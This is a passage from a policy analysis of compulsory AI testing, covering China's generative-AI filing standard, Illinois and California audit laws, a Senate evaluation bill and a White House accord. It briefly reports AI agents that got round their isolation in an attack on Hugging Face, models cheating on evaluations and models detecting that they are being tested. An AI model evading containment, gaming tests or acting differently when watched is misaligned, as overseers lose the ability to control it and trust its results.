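| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | At least 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The requirement in the last row stops a developer from passing with a model that avoids every sensitive subject. The question bank for that requirement must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes.

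Suppose a developer tests a new chatbot. Human reviewers reject 80 of 1,000 answers and software rejects 70 of 1,000, for scores of 92% and 93%. The model refuses 288 (96%) of the 300 questions it should refuse, but also 24 (8%) of the 300 it should answer. It fails because the limit on wrongful refusals is 15 and a model has to meet every requirement. The developer makes it less cautious. It now wrongly refuses only 12 questions, but it correctly refuses only 282, three short of the 285 it needs, so it fails again. Making the model more or less cautious won't be enough, because it has to get better at telling the two sets of questions apart.

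The 90% pass mark applies to the model's output before any further processing, so a developer can't reach it just by filtering that output. Developers also may not train on a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". Reviewers then check at least 4,000 training items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

The 90% pass mark and the 5% limit on data sources are in the main text of the standard. The size of the question banks, the refusal rates and the 96% mark for training data are in an appendix marked "for reference", so officials may have some freedom to depart from them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

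The samples are large enough that chance affects the results far less than in UK AISI's ten attempts at a cyber range. But the pass mark is an average, so a model can fail a whole topic and still pass. The bank needs only 50 questions on terrorism, so a random sample of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 might contain about 25. A model that answered all 25 unacceptably and everything else well would still score 97.5%. The refusal test would probably catch some of this, but it also uses an average. A 90% pass mark would be nearly useless for testing a dangerous ability, because even one useful answer about a nerve agent may be too many.

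Developers also write their own question banks, and the standard suggests that they use test questions to improve their models and then test again. It does not appear to require them to keep training questions separate from assessment questions. A high score may therefore show only that the model has learned the test questions, which makes the officials' private questions more useful than the developer's own results. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, which all develop models, helped draft the standard. Their engineers know what a test can measure, but the companies also had a say in how hard the assessment would be to pass.

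### How many services have passed

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports that 1,245 generative AI services had completed a full filing by 31 October 2026, including 133 in September and October. Provincial offices had registered another 955 applications that use models with existing filings. The total number of full filings was 302 at the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and 748 a year later, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The average therefore rose from about 37 filings a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in 2026.

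These figures count services, not models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out. They also leave out applications that officials sent back, because the CAC publishes only successful filings. In May 2024 the Chinese news site 36Kr estimated that about 45% of the country's 305 models had a filing. The other developers had not necessarily tried and failed to get one, since research institutions had built 60 of the 305 models and may never have meant to release them.

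### Licence or registration

Researchers disagree about how strict the system is. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, a scholar of Chinese AI policy, as reporting that many companies only had to register their assessments with a local office. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, found that officials treated registration more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. The evidence favours Sheehan's description for public chatbots, while Zhang's fits applications built on a model with an existing filing. One lawyer said that a developer can't really fail because it can always adjust the model and apply again, but a company whose filing is never accepted is no better off than one that is refused.

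Officials act against services that skip the process. In 2025 the CAC ran a national campaign against unfiled models and other misuse of AI, and by June platforms in Shanghai had taken down more than 2,700 non-compliant AI agents, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. The law firm Merits & Tree reports that the first phase of a 2026 campaign dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products. Where no other law sets a penalty, the Interim Measures provide for warnings, public criticism, correction orders and, in serious cases, suspension of the service.

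The rules slowed releases at first. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, reports that some companies waited several months for approval and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. He thinks enforcement has since become faster and more reasonable because officials, who had only a crude understanding of algorithms in 2022, learned from years of meetings with companies. The growing number of filings is consistent with faster enforcement, though it may also reflect more applicants.

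Sheehan also points out that Chinese developers largely caught up with American ones while working under the world's most burdensome AI rules. He does not claim that the rules helped, and he gives more weight to talent, capital and computing power. China's example shows that an industry can advance under compulsory testing. It is weaker evidence that testing does little to hold companies back, because nobody can count the products they abandoned. The exemption for research probably helped too, since a developer could keep training its next model while officials examined the last one.

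The content rules require developers to keep politically sensitive material out of their training data and filter what their models say, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. A Chinese user may get a chatbot only a few months late, but it will still leave out or distort subjects that the Communist Party wants to control.

### Dangerous abilities

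The standard's 31 risks do not include hacking ability, help with biological or chemical weapons, or loss of control over a model. A question about making a bomb could come under terrorism, but the test would check whether the model refuses to answer, not whether it is able to.

Chinese technical bodies have begun to address these dangers elsewhere. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, shows growing concern about the abuse of open models and about loss of control, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). China's most influential AI standards body published the framework, so it may shape later standards, but it is non-binding guidance. In August 2025 the industry ministry and other departments proposed ethics reviews for AI research, with a further expert review for projects such as highly autonomous decision systems.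 These reviews would cover work that the Interim Measures exempt. Under a September 2025 guide to emergencies, providers are to report serious incidents immediately, but Mondaq's examples are grave breaches of socialist core values and large data leaks.

Legislation has not gone much further. China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, but the article sets no detailed duties, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. A general AI law is on the legislature's work plans for 2025 and 2026, but the government has not published an official draft.

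Compliance Week argues that the CAC could extend its assessments to dangerous abilities without a new legal theory. New standards would define which models need the extra review and what evidence developers must file. Developers would disclose advanced hacking and autonomous abilities, and the CAC could attach conditions to a filing, such as limiting the model's release to vetted users. The proposal is practical because the CAC already has the developers' documents and can delay a launch.

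It would leave two large gaps. A model that a company uses only internally would still need no filing. The Interim Measures also don't mention publishing a model's weights. A company that offers an open model to the Chinese public has to file, but the duty apparently comes from running the service, and someone who downloads the weights for private use doesn't have to file. Many leading Chinese models are open, so a safety test would have to come before the weights go online.

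The CAC would also need different testers. Officials can judge political answers through an ordinary account, but measuring hacking ability takes cyber ranges, versions of the model with reduced safeguards, and people skilled at drawing out what the model can do. Sheehan writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that bodies under the industry ministry already do some testing and certification. The CAC might therefore not have to build all of this itself.

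### What other countries could copy

The greatest strength of the Chinese system is that a developer can't launch a model to the public until the regulator clears it, which gives the developer good reason to answer questions quickly. In the EU, a developer can refuse a test, release its model and risk a fine months later. Any law that made tests for dangerous abilities compulsory, as some American proposals would, could create the same incentive as China's system by making launch depend on the regulator's clearance.

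The CAC can also handle many filings because developers do most of the testing against a published standard and officials check their work. If officials had repeated the standard's manual check of 1,000 answers for each of the 133 services filed in September and October, they would have read 133,000 answers in two months, not counting second attempts. Developers know what to prepare, which Anthropic did not know when it received Lutnick's letter about Fable 5. But the CAC publishes neither its own questions nor its refusals, so a company stuck in repeated reviews can't show that officials treated a competitor more leniently.

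Other parts of the system would not transfer well. Courts in a country with strong free speech protections would probably strike down a requirement that chatbots give politically acceptable answers. A country that wanted to hold back dangerous frontier models would also have far fewer models to examine than the CAC does, but it would need specialists who could examine each one much more closely. UK AISI tested about 30 models in its first two years, often for weeks and with help from the developers' engineers, whereas the CAC's system accepted more than four times as many services in two months.

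## American laws, bills and pledges on outside testing

No American law appears to require developers to let outsiders test a model before release. China's internet regulator can delay a public launch until a model's answers satisfy it, but no American authority routinely has that power over frontier models. Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest developers from 2028. Two senators want to make federal testing a condition of release, and President Trump has obtained a written pledge from six companies.

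### What the states have enacted

Illinois became the third state to regulate frontier developers, after California and New York, when SB 315 became law on 6 July 2026. It was the first state to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each company must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and hire an auditor every year to check that it complies. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage,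 in a single incident.

California enacted two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating expert "independent verification organizations", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and, from 2029, bars unregistered auditors from selling audits of compliance with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

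| Law | What the auditor may see | What the auditor judges | Who receives the report | What can follow a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Everything reasonably necessary, without redactions | The developer's compliance with the act and its own plan | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the state | A civil penalty, if the developer broke the act |
| California SB 813 | Whatever the client agrees to show | The risks of a model or system | Not specified; the state gets a yearly report on the organisation's methods | Nothing automatic, but a court may take the audit into account |
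| California AB 1405 | Whatever the client agrees to show, but the report must admit any gaps | The controls a client needs to comply with state law | The client | Suggested fixes; the act's sanctions are for auditors who break its rules |

New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, also makes frontier developers publish safety plans. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither New York nor California requires independent audits. Outsiders in New York therefore gain no right of access, and the public has to rely on the developer's own account. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the act also bars private lawsuits over violations.

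### An audit of the plan

The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer follows its own plan, not whether its model is safe. Suppose the plan promises outside testers three days with each new model, the time Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra. If the testers get three days, the auditor should find the developer compliant, even if that is too short to learn much. If the plan promises 20 business days and the testers get three, the auditor has to report a material deviation. The developer could then change the plan to promise three days, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

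The act would have applied in the same way to Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause development. Anthropic would have had to justify the change publicly but could still have made it.

The audits will also come too late to affect most releases. A model released in February 2028 might not be covered by an audit until December. When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part, but it can comply by reporting that none did.

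Unlike China's filing system, the Illinois act covers models that a company uses only internally. It requires large developers to send the state's emergency management agency a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public won't see these summaries, because the act exempts them from freedom-of-information requests.

The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid note-taking and copying and require the auditor to work on the developer's premises. The agency and the attorney general are entitled only to the redacted report, even if they ask for more. If the redactions cover the evidence of a breach, officials will have to rely on the auditor's general verdict when deciding whether to investigate.

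Penalties are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can seek them, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier. Bad publicity may worry developers more, since $3 million is only 0.6% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company covered.

OpenAI might not have had to report the attack on Hugging Face under the act's incident rules. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but all but one category of incident requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining category covers a model that uses deception to get round its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents got round their isolation, but lawyers could dispute whether they deceived the company and whether they raised the risk enough.

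### Who will do the audits

Illinois forbids a developer to hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer can choose and pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. The Illinois act doesn't define "financial interest", so it may or may not cover a commercial partnership like the one between Accenture and Anthropic. California's AB 1405 is stricter, since it also rules out business and employment ties that could reasonably impair an auditor's independence. It bars auditors from assessing their own earlier work or using staff who helped run the audited activity within the past 12 months. But AB 1405's rules apply to audits of compliance with state law, and California doesn't require such an audit of frontier developers.

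Supporters compare AI audits with financial ones. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for AB 1405, told legislators that businesses could not work without audited financial statements, according to Citizen Portal. The law firm Akerman likens the Illinois act to securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves the public to judge it. An important difference is that financial auditors check every company against the same accounting rules, whereas an Illinois auditor will check each developer largely against a plan the developer wrote.

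Business groups think the AI auditing profession isn't ready. The Computer & Communications Industry Association argues that it has no standard methods, recognised credentials or agreed rules of evidence, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. The California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier draft of AB 1405 "premature" for similar reasons. Lawmakers partly conceded the point in the final text, which calls for auditors to follow recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

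SB 813 could help fill this gap. It requires working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and their criteria could spread beyond California. But California's deadline for those criteria is 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois audit duty begins, so the first Illinois auditors may have to start without them.

SB 813 also gives developers a reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from a model, whether the developer had an audit to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. The wording covers only whether an audit took place, not its result, so courts will have to decide how much credit a developer deserves for an audit that went badly.

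OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the Illinois bill, according to the television station WAND. Anthropic said the bill built on practices that leading laboratories already follow voluntarily. That makes the act easier to comply with, but suggests it will change testing more at companies that do little of it than at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that the Energy Department test the most powerful models. Hawley argued that the technology's risks "continue to grow unchecked and underreported" (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025). The White House was warning at the time that regulation could hold back innovation and help China (Axios, *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*,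 2025).

A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers would have to take part in the testing programme and, on request, hand over code, training data, model weights and architecture details. Nobody could release such a system, or publish its weights, without meeting these duties. The penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum.

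The bill would require a developer to take the test but not to pass it. The department would send the developer a formal report on the risks it found, and the developer could then release the model anyway. The power to stop a release would therefore serve only to secure access, so the bill falls short of full preclearance.

The text sets no deadline for the department to finish a test and doesn't specify whether a developer can release a model while testing continues. If taking part requires waiting for the report, the department could delay a release by working slowly; otherwise, a developer could hand over its files and release the model the same day.

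The minimum fine of $1 million would not deter a large company. A company with yearly revenue of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day, so the fine would be less than 2% of one day's sales. The government would need to seek much larger fines, or a court order, to stop a release the company badly wanted.

The bill also covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a system above the threshold. A start-up that retrained a very large open model might therefore have the same duties as OpenAI. The department would measure the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", a term that includes attacks on infrastructure and loss of control but also significant damage to civil liberties, competition and the labour market. Testers can measure hacking ability in a cyber range, but it is hard to see how they could measure a model's effect on jobs before anyone has used it.

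The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, possibly including licensing, so the sponsors treat the tests partly as a way to gather evidence for later rules. As of June 2026, the bill's last recorded action was its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025).

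### Other federal bills and the threat to state laws

The "Great American AI Act", a bipartisan discussion draft from two members of Congress, is closer to Illinois's approach. Large developers would hire independent verification organisations licensed and overseen by the federal government, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Licensing would make it harder for developers to hire an incompetent auditor, though they would still choose among the licensed ones. The draft also covers security testing of frontier models, according to the Congressional Research Service.

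Representative Jay Obernolte's bill would establish CAISI in law. A statute could define the centre's duties and make it harder for a commerce secretary to drop them. Developers could still refuse to give the centre access to unreleased models unless the statute also required them to cooperate.

Congress can override state laws, but none of these bills has passed. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Illinois and California enacted their laws in the following months. The White House accord doesn't override state laws either, because it has no legal force.

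The Illinois act has a procedure for recognising federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as its own. Its audit requirement is more vulnerable to a change in federal law. If Congress overrode state rules before 2028 without requiring audits itself, the country would lose its only compulsory audits of frontier developers before any had begun.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed a one-page accord with Trump. He called its standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check that they work, an external auditor and board review. The controls are meant to monitor models during training and use, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats, according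 to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

For two months the accord had no public timetable. At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form the internal team by 31 December, CNA reports. They also committed to having minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and they aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The auditors could therefore start work a month before the standards they are supposed to check are in place.

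The signatories have publicly done little under the accord beyond setting these dates. Anthropic and OpenAI have given outside evaluators considerable access, but they promised it more than two weeks before they signed. The White House's account of the December meeting doesn't specify what auditors may see, whether they can publish their findings, or what happens if a company misses a deadline.

The Illinois act may give the pledge some legal weight. From 1 January 2027, it will forbid frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A signatory could therefore face a penalty for falsely claiming to have completed a safety audit, but not for openly abandoning the accord.

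At the time of the signing, the White House was considering whether to make the accord legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI by about 1 February 2027, one day after the companies' last deadline. If the companies miss their deadlines, the force will have good evidence that a pledge isn't enough.

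### The case for preclearance

Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks. He wants the government to be able "to block the release of systems that pose an unacceptable national security risk". China's state broadcaster, CGTN (2026), quotes him as welcoming Executive Order 14409 but calling voluntary frameworks insufficient.

The release of GPT-6 Astra illustrates the problem he has in mind. UK AISI found troubling behaviour beforehand but could not delay the release. OpenAI judged that its safeguards were good enough, and the people whose software the model might attack had no say in that judgement.

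The June order against Anthropic is another argument for a preclearance statute, which could replace such improvised powers with published criteria, a time limit for officials and a right of appeal. But if officials also kept the old powers, a developer could pass the official test and still receive a letter like Lutnick's.

### Delay and large companies

Trump cancelled a signing event in May 2026 because he disliked an earlier version of Executive Order 14409 and feared that it would endanger America's lead over China, according to Fortune (2026). The White House cut the review window from 90 days to 30 before he signed the order. The difference matters at the current pace of releases. OpenAI put GPT-5.6 Sol on general sale on 9 July and began releasing Astra 56 days later, so a 30-day wait would have taken up just over half of the time between them, and a 90-day wait would have been longer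 than all of it.

Officials could reduce the delay by testing while the developer finishes its own tests, as outside evaluators do now. Some delay would remain, and it would also affect hospitals and banks that want a new model to find flaws in their software. Chinese developers largely caught up despite such delays, so the comparison with China helps opponents less than it seems to.

Preclearance may also favour large companies, which can afford a compliance department and a month without sales, and are more likely to help write the tests. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the unpublished federal framework, which officials discussed with the largest companies at the White House in August. That framework is voluntary, so leaving testing voluntary doesn't prevent such favouritism. A statute with public criteria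 might reduce it.

Illinois exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less from its audits, which protects start-ups but would miss a small company with a dangerous model. The Senate bill bases its threshold on computing power alone, so it would cover that company but might also burden companies with harmless models.

### Tests that can be wrong

A regulator that can refuse a release needs a more reliable test than an evaluator that only gives advice. Suppose officials examine 20 models a year, two of which are too dangerous to release. Their test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. On average, it will fail 1.8 dangerous models and 1.8 safe ones each year, so half of the refusals will be mistakes. It will also clear a dangerous model about once every five years.

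These error rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied so much with how cheating was scored that, if there had been a pass mark, the decision could have depended on the scoring rule. A pass is even less trustworthy when a model detects that it is being tested.

Preclearance could still be reasonable, because a wrongful refusal delays a developer's sales by some weeks while testers look again, whereas a wrongly cleared model might help someone start an epidemic. Officials could also begin with the few abilities they can test best, and limit who can use a model before they refuse its release outright. But the weakness of current tests is a good reason to require developers to give testers access first, so that governments have results from many models before they have to set a pass mark.

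### Speech and trade secrets

American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require official permission to publish something. Developers would argue that a model's answers or its published weights are speech, and courts have not settled either question. A rule about whether a model can break into a power company's network would be much easier to defend than one about what it tells voters. The Illinois act largely avoids the problem because, as Akerman points out, it does not let the state declare a model or its outputs good or bad. Developers could still challenge its requirement that companies publish information, but on narrower grounds.

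The objection about trade secrets is more practical. The Senate bill would let the Energy Department demand weights and training data, but it has no rules for protecting them. The criminal law against leaks by federal employees does little against foreign hackers. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems, as Executive Order 14409 might do, could make those systems a target. Testing on the developer's premises would answer much of this objection, as in the EU.

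### Models from abroad and open weights

The Senate bill counts publishing a model's weights as a release, so American developers would have to take part in testing before they put weights online. Nobody can recall published weights, so a check before release has the clearest advantage over an audit a year later in these cases.

The bill's wording could also cover a foreign developer that offers its model in the United States. But a Chinese company with no American assets could ignore the fines. The government might stop American cloud companies from hosting the company's model, though the bill doesn't clearly provide for that. Private users could still download the weights.

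Preclearance adds little protection when foreign models already have the same ability, as Anthropic argued in the dispute over Fable 5. The case for preclearance is much stronger when only one or two American developers have reached an ability. Holding back a model with that ability for a few months would give software makers time to fix the flaws it can find before a foreign or open model can find them too.
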